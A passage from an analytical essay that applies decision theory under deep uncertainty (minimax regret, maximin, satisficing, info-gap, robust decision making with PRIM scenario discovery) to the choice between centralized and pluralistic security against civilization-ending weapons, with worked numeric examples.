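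Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, because a single extreme option affects the median less. This doesn't help when there are only three options. Among the original three arrangements, the intermediate one has the median score in both worlds, so it becomes the benchmark and wins automatically. In the set of three that includes ungoverned pluralism, ordinary pluralistic security wins for the same reason.

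Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. If arrangement A scores 3, 2, 1 across three worlds, B scores 1, 3, 2, and C scores 2, 1, 3, then minimax regret, applied to two arrangements at a time, ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. A committee that voted on pairs could end up with any of the three, depending on the order of the votes. This can't happen with only two worlds, because each pairwise comparison is then a comparison of averages.

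### What each rule gives up

Since the rules disagree, theorists have asked which general requirements each one meets. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an early study of this kind. John Milnor had only recently finished his undergraduate degree and was starting a doctorate in knot theory. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and equal probabilities all satisfy certain basic requirements. For example, an option that is better in every state must rank higher, and the names of the options and states must make no difference. The rules part ways on four others:

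| Requirement | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option that nobody picks doesn't change the choice | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Adding the same bonus to every option in one world doesn't change the choice | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |
| Splitting one world into two with identical scores doesn't change the choice | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
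| A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | yes | **no** | yes | yes |

The security table shows each of these failures apart from minimax regret's, which ungoverned pluralism has already supplied.

Suppose the physics that makes weapons cheap also makes energy cheap, which adds 10 points to every arrangement in the offense-dominant world. Centralized security now scores 70 and 45, and the intermediate arrangement 50 and 70. The worst cases are now 45 and 50, so maximin switches from centralized to intermediate, even though cheap energy has nothing to do with who controls the weapons. Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.8 also switches. Regrets don't change, because the bonus raises the best score as much as the others.

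If we divide the defense-dominant world into one with life on Mars and one without, and give each of the three resulting worlds a probability of one third, the probability of offense dominance drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The average score of pluralistic security rises from 47.5 to 60 and that of centralized security falls from 52.5 to 50, so the choice reverses. Denœux uses life on Mars to make the same point about an investor choosing shares. Minimax regret gives the same choice as equal probabilities on the undivided table, but the split doesn't affect it, because duplicating a column can't change the largest regret in a row.

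At α = 5/12, Hurwicz's rule gives centralized and pluralistic security the same value, 53.75. An even mixture of the two would score 35 at worst and 65 at best, for a value of only 52.5. The rule therefore ranks hedging between the two below choosing either one.

No rule can meet all four requirements along with the basic ones. A rule that ignores bonuses can depend only on the differences between options within each world, so the regrets alone determine its choices. Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous rule of this kind that also ignores unchosen options is equivalent to maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. A rule that treats the worlds alike must make those probabilities equal, which fails when somebody splits a world.

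Stoye (2011), in *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity*, finds that minimax regret differs from maximin by satisfying *independence*, a standard requirement of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same third option. Maximin can violate this. Suppose there is an even chance that an outside event will make the decision irrelevant, leaving the civilization with 100 in the offense-dominant world and 0 in the defense-dominant world whatever it decided. With this chance included, centralized security scores 80 in the offense-dominant world and 22.5 in the defense-dominant world, while pluralistic security scores 55 and 42.5. A civilization using maximin would plan for pluralism before it knew whether the event would happen, but would switch to centralization once it learned that the event wouldn't.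 Under minimax regret, its choice would be the same in both cases, because the chance of the event halves every regret.

Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) relies on weaker conditions about the menu. As Anderson and Zachary explain them, the first applies when no option's result depends on the scenario, and means that an extra option can't change the choice unless it is chosen itself. The second applies the same rule to an extra option that doesn't beat the best existing option in any scenario. The intermediate arrangement meets this second condition because it comes second in both worlds. It can be chosen, but adding it can't switch the choice from one pure option to the other. Only an arrangement that outperforms every existing option in some world can do that, so those are the additions to examine most closely. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*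 (2026) goes further and derives a version of minimax regret that ignores unchosen options within a limited class of choices.

Gulko and Leung's own rule, *maximin safety*, lacks even this protection. It measures how far each option is above the worst one in each state. The two pure options tie at zero, because each is the worst in one world. If we add a brutal world government worth 50 and 20, which is worse than ordinary centralized security in both worlds, centralized security wins with a margin of at least 25. People do behave like this, though it sounds absurd. Gulko and Leung cite an experiment in which 36% of people chose a pen over $6 in cash. In another group, which was also offered an uglier pen, 46% chose the original pen.

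Denœux finds the arguments against minimax regret and equal probabilities convincing, and cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz in favor of Hurwicz's rule. The theorem shows that, under some regularity conditions, a rule that respects dominance and ignores unchosen options, duplicate states and relabeling can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. But for the choice between centralized and pluralistic security, failing the bonus requirement seems worse than depending on the menu. The two worlds may differ in countless ways that no security arrangement would affect, and nobody can estimate those differences, whereas people can at least write down the menu and argue about it.

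### Dividing the population

If neither pure option is safe, one might give some people one option and the rest the other. The economist Charles Manski, who wrote *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, has studied this approach for medical treatments. A doctor may not know whether to treat patients at risk of an illness aggressively, which might prevent it, or only watch them, which spares them the side effects. Giving everyone the same treatment risks making the same mistake with everyone. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes Manski's result that, in a case with missing data, minimax regret splits the patients between the two treatments unless one treatment dominates the other.

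To apply this to security, put a share δ of civilization under centralized security and the rest under pluralistic security, and suppose that values simply add up. The regret is 50(1 − δ) if offense dominates and 40δ if defense dominates. Raising δ lowers one and raises the other, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

50(1 − δ) = 40δ, so δ = 50/90 ≈ 0.56

The largest regret is then 40 × 50/90 ≈ 22.2, compared with 40 for full centralization. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general formula for the largest regret as *z*(1 − *z*), where *z* is the best share and the two possible losses add up to one. Here the losses add up to 90, so the largest regret is 90 × 5/9 × 4/9, which is again about 22.2. The calculation also confirms the earlier choice between the pure options, because a planner who has to treat everyone alike should pick the option with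 the larger share.

The split would score about 37.8 in the offense-dominant world and 62.8 in the defense-dominant one. The intermediate arrangement scores higher in both, at 40 and 70, so the split is useful only if no such arrangement is available.

A more basic difficulty is that studies of treatments usually assume, as Dominitz and Manski put it, that the treatment one person receives doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That is reasonable for a pill with side effects, but not for protection against weapons that can destroy everyone, because the 44% of civilization outside the authority's control could still release them. If that happened, the authority's subjects would die with everybody else. Full pluralism would then dominate the split, since both would score 10 in the offense-dominant world, while in the defense-dominant world pluralism would score 85 and the split 62.8.

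Real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the centralized part keeps a fraction *k* of the benefit that full centralization would have given it. The regret in the offense-dominant world is then 50 − 27.8*k*, so this split has a lower maximum regret than full centralization only if *k* is above 0.36. Walls, oceans or light-years of distance might keep *k* that high against armies. They would protect much less against a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, and not at all against vacuum decay.

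A civilization could instead draw lots, with a 5/9 chance of centralizing. In theory, this works as well as the divisible split because the expected scores are the same. But after the draw, everyone lives under one arrangement and faces its full regret of 40 or 50, so the losers would have good reason to demand another draw. An intermediate arrangement, which divides control by technology instead of by population, is more promising.

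Manski and Jeff Dominitz don't recommend any of this in their work on superintelligence, which considers whether AI will do better than people at problems caused by missing data. In one of their examples, a May 2024 election poll, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and more polling with the same response rate would hardly narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current approach to machine learning will supply credible assumptions better than people do, though they don't rule out that some future AI will find an approach nobody can now imagine.

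They don't recommend a security policy for AI or a way to divide control over it. They also decline to rank maximin, minimax regret and expected value, and say there is no consensus on which to use. Their practical advice is about the list of possible states. A list that is too short makes some options look dominated when they aren't, and one that is too long keeps bad options under consideration. Someone certain that defense will dominate would reject centralized security without needing any of these rules, and any mistake would come from that certainty.

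### Whether the worlds share a scale

Minimax regret compares a shortfall of 50 points in one world with a shortfall of 40 in another, so a point must have the same value in both. Adding a constant to all of one world's scores leaves the regrets unchanged, but multiplying those scores by a constant can change the choice. If each point in the defense-dominant world is worth *k* points in the other, centralized security's largest regret becomes 40*k* while pluralistic security's stays at 50. The rule then switches from centralized to pluralistic security once *k* exceeds 1.25.

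It would be easy to make an error of that size without noticing. The best possible future might include thousands of thriving societies that never have to fear one another if defense dominates, but it might be much smaller if offense dominates. Scoring each world as a percentage of its own best future would hide that difference. The choice of the intermediate arrangement is less sensitive to such errors, since minimax regret selects it for any *k* between 0.5 and about 3.3. Maximin also depends on the common scale, and with all three options available it switches to the intermediate arrangement if *k* falls below about 0.89.

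Puppe and Schlag (2006) show in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that the axioms themselves rely on comparisons of this kind. Milnor's proofs assume that the same outcomes are possible in every state. If a firm's profits in any recession are lower than its profits in any boom, no outcome can occur in both states, so the requirement to treat the states alike never applies. A rule that ignored the recession and applied maximin to the boom would then satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Minimax regret has the same problem, although it uses only differences within each state.

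Puppe and Schlag show that some overlap between the ranges of possible payoffs is enough to restore the results if an independence axiom is added or strengthened. The ranges in the security table overlap, with scores from 10 to 60 in one world and from 45 to 85 in the other. But if every future in an offense-dominant world were worse than every future in a defense-dominant one, the axioms would no longer imply that a civilization should concentrate on the worse world.

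### Extinction and permanent tyranny

The score of 10 for pluralistic security treats the probable end of civilization as bad, but comparable to the other outcomes. Many people would object that extinction also deprives all future generations of their lives, so its score should be far lower. If they replaced the 10 with −1,000,000, the largest regret of pluralistic security would become 1,000,060, and the other numbers in the table would hardly matter. Someone who maximized expected value would then prefer centralized to pluralistic security if the probability of offense dominance was above about 1 in 25,000. Someone who used minimax regret or maximin would choose centralized security however small that probability was.

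The intermediate arrangement would probably lose as well. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would lower its score in the offense-dominant world by about 1,000 points, far more than centralized security could lose in the other world. But the authority might also fail to prevent extinction. At these stakes, a difference of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of extinction between two arrangements is worth 100 points, the full width of the original scale, and nobody can estimate those chances nearly that precisely.

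Scoring extinction at −1,000,000 also implies a judgment about freedom. If the scale is adjusted so that extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 100, every other score in the table is above 99.99. That includes the 45 for a world government in a defense-dominant world, which is an average over outcomes from dull competence to permanent tyranny. Treating extinction as outweighing everything else therefore implies that an endless tyranny would be nearly as good as the best possible future. Few people who worry about extinction believe that. If they worry because extinction would prevent all the good lives that might have followed, they should count a tyranny that lasts just as long and keeps most of those lives from being good as a comparable loss.

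Suppose, then, that permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, and that both are so bad that no other outcome matters. Let *e* be the chance of extinction under pluralistic security if offense dominates, and *t* the chance that a central authority becomes a permanent tyranny, whether offense or defense dominates. Assume that pluralism carries neither risk if defense dominates and that the authority always prevents extinction. If either catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the largest regret from centralized security is *t*, in the defense-dominant world. The largest regret from pluralistic security is *e* − *t*, in the offense-dominant world, because centralizing there would have replaced an extinction risk of *e* with a tyranny risk of *t*. Minimax regret therefore favors centralizing only if *e* is more than twice *t*. If the chance of extinction is 80%, it favors centralizing when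 the chance of permanent tyranny is 30% but not when it is 45%. Maximin favors centralizing whenever the chance of tyranny is below 80%.

Extreme stakes therefore favor centralization only for people who think permanent tyranny is much less bad than extinction, or that capture is much less likely. For someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, the same calculation can favor pluralism just as strongly.

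## Rules that ask only for a good enough result

Under maximin and minimax regret, an arrangement has to beat the others. Under satisficing, it only has to reach a threshold.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes Simon's version as a search in which the decision-maker examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the threshold. This saves effort, but the result depends on the order of the search. A civilization that wanted at least 40 points in both worlds could accept either centralized security or the intermediate arrangement, so it would adopt whichever it examined first.

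People who already have all three arrangements to choose from can compare them using *robust satisficing*, a rule proposed in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011). They decide what outcome is good enough, then choose the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

### Counting the scenarios that pass

One way to measure "widest" is the *domain criterion*, which goes back to the operations researcher Martin Starr in the 1960s. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes the form now common in water planning, which measures the share of the space of plausible futures where an option is good enough. Analysts often simplify this to the fraction of scenarios where it is.

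Two worlds are too few for this. At a threshold of 55, for example, each of the three arrangements passes in exactly one of them. So let the mature balance be a number *t* that runs from 0 (defense-dominant) to 1 (offense-dominant), and assume that each arrangement's value changes in a straight line between its two scores:

- centralized security: 45 + 15*t*
- pluralistic security: 85 − 75*t*
- intermediate arrangement: 70 − 30*t*

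At a threshold of 55, the intermediate arrangement passes when 70 − 30*t* ≥ 55, which means *t* ≤ 0.5, or half the range. The same calculation gives the other shares:

| Threshold | Centralized | Pluralistic | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| 55 | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 65 | 0% | 27% | 17% |

Centralized security wins at thresholds between 40 and 50, the intermediate arrangement between 50 and 60, and pluralistic security between 60 and 85. From 10 to 40, centralized security and the intermediate arrangement tie because both pass everywhere. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that passing robustly could be only a necessary condition, which would let people break such ties on other grounds.

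The switches at 50 and 60 correspond to the two switches in Hurwicz's rule, where the weight α on the worst case was 2/3 and 1/3. When values change in a straight line, an arrangement scores at least *H*(α) over exactly a share α of the range. The arrangement that reaches a threshold over the largest share of the range is therefore also the one whose Hurwicz score can reach it with the most weight on the worst case.

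A higher threshold thus works like a lower α, which means more optimism. This is odd, because McPhail and colleagues associate a very high threshold with strong aversion to risk. Here, a threshold of 65 selects pluralistic security, even though it has the lowest worst score of the three, because the rule ignores how badly an option fails. If offense dominates, pluralistic security scores 10 and centralized security scores 60, but both fail at a threshold of 65. Pluralistic security would still win if its score of 10 meant certain extinction, as long as it passed in the same futures.

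Starr's original criterion had no threshold. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, it considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the states, weights them equally, and selects the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of them. With two worlds, each assignment is a single value of *t*, the probability of offense dominance, and the three lines above give the expected scores. Pluralistic security is best when *t* is below 1/3, the intermediate arrangement when *t* is between 1/3 and 5/9, and centralized security when *t* is above 5/9. Centralized security is thus best under 44% of the assignments, and the intermediate arrangement comes last with 22%. A compromise does badly under this version because assignments where it is a close second don't count in its favor.

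### What could justify a threshold

If raising the threshold from 49 to 61 can change the choice from a world authority to independent powers, people need a good reason for where they set it. McPhail and colleagues recommend threshold rules for hard constraints, such as a city's need for enough water to meet demand. For a civilization, the constraint might be survival, basic liberties or the ability to recover from a mistake.

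Survival is the closest match to the city's water, but a minimum score doesn't guarantee it. A score of 42 could mean a mediocre future for certain, or equal chances of extinction, scored at 0, and a future scored at 84. Anyone who cares about survival would do better to set a minimum probability of survival instead. Even that is a low standard, because a civilization that lost 90% of its people could still count as having survived.

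A threshold for basic liberties might require that people can speak freely, keep some privacy and remove their rulers. But such a threshold can settle the choice by definition. If constant surveillance violates a basic liberty, Bostrom's freedom tags fail in every scenario, however dangerous the weapons are. Likewise, requiring that no independent power ever be able to start a catastrophe rules out pluralism from the start. Either requirement might be right, but counting the scenarios in which an option meets it adds nothing to the argument for it.

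Recoverability, or whether later generations could still correct what went wrong, looks more promising as a test. Extinction and permanent tyranny fail it. A dull world government passes if its people could dissolve it, and a terrible war passes if the survivors could rebuild. The test therefore covers the main danger of each arrangement, and people can apply it without agreeing on how to score the futures that pass. They would still have to judge in advance whether a world authority could be removed, and Caplan's and Buterin's arguments about lasting tyranny suggest that its founders couldn't be sure.

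People could also set several requirements at once. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) recommends this after a study of urban water supply in North Carolina, on condition that analysts take care in finding out what the people concerned require. On the security choice, the number of requirements can matter as much as their level. Take the two pure options, and assume that:

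- under pluralistic security, the chance of extinction rises in a straight line from 0 at *t* = 0 to 80% at *t* = 1, and there is no risk of a worldwide tyranny
- under centralized security, there is no risk of extinction, but a 30% chance of permanent tyranny at every balance

If the only requirement is a chance of extinction of at most 10%, centralized security passes across the whole range and pluralistic security passes in an eighth of it. If the chance of permanent tyranny must also be at most 10%, centralized security passes nowhere, and pluralistic security wins because it still passes in that eighth. But it fails the extinction requirement in the rest of the range. With so small a winning share, it makes more sense to look for better arrangements or reconsider the requirements than to adopt pluralistic security.

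### How dividing the range changes the share

The shares also depend on how the range is divided into scenarios. With five scenarios, at *t* = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a threshold of 55, the intermediate arrangement passes in three and each pure option in two. If a weapons analyst then splits each of the last two scenarios into three, according to whether the main threat is a pathogen, a swarm of machines or an attack on software, there are nine scenarios. Centralized security passes in six of them, the intermediate arrangement still in three, and pluralistic security still in two. Centralized security now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about the mature balance.

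Spacing the scenarios evenly doesn't solve the problem, because people can measure the balance in more than one way. Say that *t* = 0 means that preventing an attack costs a tenth as much as making it, *t* = 0.5 means that the costs are equal, and *t* = 1 means that prevention costs ten times as much, with *t* following the logarithm of the ratio in between. An analyst could space the scenarios evenly in *t*, in dollars of defense per dollar of attack, or in dollars of attack per dollar of defense. At a threshold of 55, the shares are:

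| Evenly spaced in | Centralized | Pluralistic | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Defense cost per dollar of attack | 79% | 5% | 9% |
| Attack cost per dollar of defense | 4% | 85% | 91% |

The last row inverts the ratio used in the row above it. Most of the values between 0.1 and 10 are above 1, so whichever cost is in the numerator is larger in most scenarios.

Counting scenarios thus gives them implicit weights, which is awkward for a method meant for people who can't agree on probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an early paper on robustness by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), who acknowledged that their measure, a share of acceptable outcomes, was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities and valuing every acceptable outcome at 1 and every other at 0. Mogensen and Thorstad find it hard to deny that using such a share implicitly assigns probabilities,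 since exactly one of the possible states is the true one.

The weights don't always matter, though. At a threshold of 42, centralized security passes everywhere, so it wins or ties under any division of the range. At 65, centralized security passes nowhere, and pluralistic security passes wherever the intermediate arrangement does and in some other places, so pluralistic security wins or ties under any weighting. The division can change the winner only at thresholds between 45 and 60, where centralized security passes at one end of the range and its rivals pass at the other.

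*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) compared 4,611 ways for an imaginary town to limit the pollution it releases into a lake. The scenarios were spread evenly, clustered around four points, or ranged from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the spread often changed the robustness scores by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on the ranking of the strategies. A likely reason is that conditions such as heavy natural pollution are bad for every strategy. In the security choice, centralization does best in the same conditions that ruin pluralism, so the rankings should depend more on which scenarios are used.

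*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin and finds that the most robust solutions differ in important ways from one group of climate scenarios to another.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel and one of the three proponents of robust satisficing, has developed a method that doesn't count scenarios at all. *Info-gap theory* starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before an option stops being good enough. Let *t*₀ be the estimate of the mature balance and *c* the threshold. The *robustness* of arrangement *a* is:

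the largest *h* such that *v*(*a*, *t*) ≥ *c* for every *t* within *h* of *t*₀

If the arrangement fails at the estimate itself, its robustness is 0. The rule is to choose the arrangement with the greatest robustness.

At a threshold of 50, centralized security passes when *t* is at least 0.33, pluralistic security when it is at most 0.47, and the intermediate arrangement when it is at most 0.67. The distance from the estimate to these limits gives the robustness of each:

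| Estimate | Centralized | Pluralistic | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| *t*₀ = 0.7 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks the balance somewhat favors defense should choose the intermediate arrangement, which stays acceptable even if the balance turns out to slightly favor offense. Someone who thinks it somewhat favors offense should centralize, since only centralized security is acceptable at that estimate. The intermediate arrangement scores 49 there, one point too low.

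Ben-Haim (2010) also describes *opportuneness*, which measures how wrong the estimate would have to be to make a windfall possible. If a windfall means 75 points and the estimate is 0.3, pluralistic security needs an error of 0.17 toward defense, the same size as the error toward offense that would make it fail. The other two arrangements can't reach 75 whatever the true value is. Ben-Haim expects most planners to care mainly about robustness, but opportuneness shows what they would give up by choosing the safer compromise.

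### The dispute over info-gap

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has two main objections. The first is that info-gap isn't new. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proves that it is a special case of maximin. The decision maker chooses an arrangement and a distance *h*. The worst-case payoff is *h* if the arrangement passes at every balance within *h* of the estimate, and 0 otherwise. Maximizing this payoff gives exactly the info-gap choice.

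Ben-Haim replies that the two rules can still recommend different things. If the estimate is 0.3 but the true balance could be anywhere from 0 to 1, maximin selects centralized security because it guarantees 45. But if the civilization needs 50, centralized security falls short even if the estimate is correct. Info-gap selects the intermediate arrangement instead. Maximin would make the same choice if the estimate were assumed to be off by at most 0.37, and Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe the choice this way. But he points out that the people choosing can't adjust their beliefs to make the worst case acceptable.

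Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right on this point, because Sniedovich's proof changes the payoffs, while Ben-Haim compares the rules on the original ones. The proof matters for the claim in Ben-Haim's books that info-gap is radically different from every earlier theory, but it doesn't make the method's advice any worse.

Sniedovich's second objection is more serious. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, yet info-gap examines only the values around it. With an estimate of 0.3, the search stops at 0.67, where the last of the three arrangements fails. Values beyond that don't affect the result, so the three robustness figures would stay the same even if technology allowed attackers a hundred-to-one advantage, far off the end of the scale.

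The choice can also change with the estimate. Sniedovich shows this with an investor who divides a budget between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. Under info-gap, the investor puts 60% of the money in the first if the best estimates of their values are 16 and 14, and half in each if the estimates are 20 and 20. When the estimates are little better than guesses, the investor has no reason to prefer either answer. On the security table with a threshold of 50, the choice switches from the intermediate arrangement to centralized security when the estimate of the mature balance passes 0.5, and nobody can tell whether that balance is closer to 0.49 or 0.51.

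Ben-Haim denies that the method is local, because it uses ever larger ranges around the estimate, usually without limit, instead of fixing how wrong the estimate might be. Nor does it assume that the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. He also denies that it treats the possibilities as equally likely, because it doesn't assign them any likelihoods. He says that under certain conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows how likely success is.

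The reply shows that nothing limits the search in advance, but each option's score still depends only on the failure closest to the estimate. Passing everywhere else does not raise the score. With an estimate of 0.34 and a threshold of 50, centralized security has a robustness of less than 0.01 and pluralistic security 0.13, so info-gap ranks pluralism higher. Yet centralized security meets the threshold on 67% of the *t* scale, and pluralistic security on 47%. If every value of *t* were equally likely, centralized security would be more likely to succeed. The ranking also fits poorly with the standard that Ben-Haim himself proposed with Schwartz and Dacso, which favors the option that is good enough under the widest set of circumstances.

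McPhail and colleagues agree with Sniedovich that info-gap is unsuited to deep uncertainty, and they leave it out of their comparison. That seems right for the mature balance if the aim is to choose an arrangement, because no one has an estimate reliable enough to have so much influence on the choice. Info-gap is more useful for testing a view that someone already holds. If an advocate of pluralism puts the balance at 0.3 and would accept nothing below 50, the method shows that an error of 0.17 is enough to defeat the proposal. Others can then ask the advocate what evidence rules out an error of that size.

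## Robust decision making applied to the choice

Unlike info-gap theory, robust decision making (RDM) doesn't need a best estimate to start from. Analysts use simulations to find where a strategy fails, then try to repair it, and leave any argument about probabilities until the end.

### RAND's procedure

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on sustainable development in the twenty-first century. They began by sorting everything relevant under four letters, XLRM:

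- X, the exogenous uncertainties, which decision makers can't control, such as the rate of economic growth
- L, the policy levers, which are the actions available in the near term
- R, the relationships that connect the levers and uncertainties to results
- M, the measures by which people judge those results

The researchers modeled the relationships by adapting Wonderland, a simple computer model of the economy, population and pollution, and gave it 43 uncertain inputs. More detailed models were available, but none could produce a wide enough range of futures. The researchers never treated a run of Wonderland as a forecast. They used four measures of success because people disagree about what a good future is. Two measures counted income and length of life, and the other two also counted the state of the environment. Each pair had one measure for the rich countries and one for the whole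 world.

They then took a candidate strategy and looked for futures in which it would fail. One of the first, "Slight Speed-Up", made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. Judged by income and longevity in the rich countries, it was close to the best available strategy in nearly every future. But when the researchers also counted the environment and the rest of the world, it did terribly in every future where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell.

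No fixed rate of improvement did well on all four measures, so the researchers designed strategies that change over time. Their final strategy, "Safety Valve", sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts policy every year to reach them within a cost limit.

Safety Valve still failed in a few futures. The researchers brought in probabilities only at this point. They varied the probability of those futures to see how likely a person would have to think them before another strategy became the better choice, rather than trying to guess the right probabilities. They also asked colleagues to play the interested parties and invent surprises, and they tested the strategy against those.

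This order suits people who disagree about the mature balance. They can first work out together where each arrangement fails, and may then need to argue about only one or two probabilities.

RDM needs a list of promising strategies to start from. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, point out that such a list is hard to draw up when people have several conflicting goals, and they compare later versions of RDM that use search algorithms to generate the candidates. For the security choice, the purely centralized and purely pluralistic arrangements are obvious starting points, but it is difficult to find strategies that improve on them.

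### A small model of attack and capture

*The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017) treats a simulation as a function, M = f(X, L), that maps uncertainties X and levers L to outcomes M. We can learn a good deal about the choice between centralized and pluralistic security from a function simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose that *N* actors are each able to destroy civilization. Each of them tries with probability *p* in any year, and defenses stop a share *d* of the attempts. The yearly hazard under pluralistic security is then:

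pluralistic hazard = *N* · *p* · (1 − *d*)

A central authority brings a yearly rate of capture, *c*. It also fails to stop a share *r* of the attacks that would have succeeded under pluralism:

centralized hazard = *c* + *r* × (pluralistic hazard)

If the hazard stays constant, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−100 × hazard). "Surviving" means that nobody destroys the civilization or captures its central authority, so capture counts as much as destruction in the model. Someone who thinks capture is only half as bad could get a rough answer by halving *c*.

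The following table sets *p* at one in a million and *c* at 0.002, or one capture every 500 years on average. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Actors (*N*) | Share stopped by defenses (*d*) | Share the authority misses (*r*) | Century survival, pluralistic | Century survival, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.819 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | nearly 0 | 0.779 |
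| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | nearly 0 | 0.006 |

The capture rate is about 40 times the yearly rate implied by Caplan's guess about a lasting world tyranny. It may look high by comparison, but it applies only if a world government exists, whereas his guess includes the chance that none forms.

Centralized security gives the better chance of survival when its hazard is the lower of the two:

*c* + *r* · *N* · *p* · (1 − *d*) < *N* · *p* · (1 − *d*)

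Subtracting the second term on the left from both sides gives:

*N* · *p* · (1 − *d*) · (1 − *r*) > *c*

The left side is the rate at which the authority prevents catastrophes, and the right side is the rate at which the authority itself becomes a catastrophe. With the table's values for *p* and *c*, and *r* at 0.001, centralizing is safer once *N*(1 − *d*) exceeds about 2,000. That threshold corresponds to about 20,000 actors if defenses stop 90% of attacks, or about two million if they stop 99.9%. Pluralism is safer in the first row of the table, which has only 10,000 actors and defenses that stop 90%.

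This condition hardly depends on *r*. Raising *r* from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the left side by only a tenth, and centralization still wins in the last row of the table. But its survival chance there is only 0.6%, so it makes sense to test each arrangement against a fixed standard as well as against its rival. If the standard were at least an even chance of surviving the century, an authority facing a million actors and weak defenses could miss no more than about 1% of the attacks that got past those defenses.

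The pluralistic half of the model resembles published models. Stone's formula for a civilization spread over many star systems has the same structure, with centuries in place of years and no term for defense. John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2019) uses two parameters, one for the lethality of a civilization's biotechnology and one for the civilization's psychology and social conditions. Sotos shows that the civilization's expected lifetime is less than one divided by the product of the two. He used publication data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to inform the first parameter. Even with optimistic values for the second, he found a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilization.

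The corresponding figure here is 1/(*N* · *p*), which is 100 years for 10,000 actors, or 1,000 years if defenses stop 90% of attacks. Neither Stone's formula nor Sotos's has a term for capture, so they can show how dangerous pluralism is but not whether centralization would be safer.

### How scenario discovery works

Analysts can use algebra to find the failure condition in a model with five inputs, but they need a computer to search for it in Wonderland, which has 43. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that a "scenario" in this method is a region of possible futures in which a policy performs poorly. The usual algorithms describe such a region as a *box*, a short list of limits on the inputs, such as growth above one figure and efficiency below another.

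Two measures show how well a box fits. Call a future "of interest" if the strategy fails in it. Then:

density = futures of interest in the box / all futures in the box

coverage = futures of interest in the box / all futures of interest

A box drawn around every future has full coverage but doesn't identify the conditions that lead to failure. Shrinking it to a single failure raises its density to 100% but leaves out all the others. Bryant adds a third measure, interpretability, which falls as the boxes become more numerous or restrict more inputs. There is no generally accepted way to combine the three, so the analyst has to choose among boxes.

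The most common algorithm is the *Patient Rule Induction Method*, or PRIM. It starts with a box around all the futures and tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each input's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest density, then repeats this on the smaller box. It is called "patient" because each slice is thin. Afterwards it can move a limit back out if the cuts went too far. It can also set aside the futures it has captured and look for a second box among the rest.

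The security model is small enough to do this by hand. Let *N* be 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, one million or ten million. Let defenses stop none of the attacks, 90%, 99% or 99.9%, and let the yearly capture rate be 0.0002, 0.002 or 0.02. Keep *p* at one in a million and *r* at 0.001. That makes 60 futures, and in 30 of them centralized security survives more often. Those 30 are the futures of interest, because pluralism is the wrong choice there. PRIM's cuts then go as follows:

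| Cut | Futures left | Of interest | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 50% | 100% |
| Drop 1,000 actors | 48 | 29 | 60% | 97% |
| Drop 10,000 actors | 36 | 26 | 72% | 87% |
| Drop defenses that stop 99.9% | 27 | 23 | 85% | 77% |
| Drop defenses that stop 99% | 18 | 17 | 94% | 57% |
| Drop 100,000 actors | 12 | 12 | 100% | 40% |

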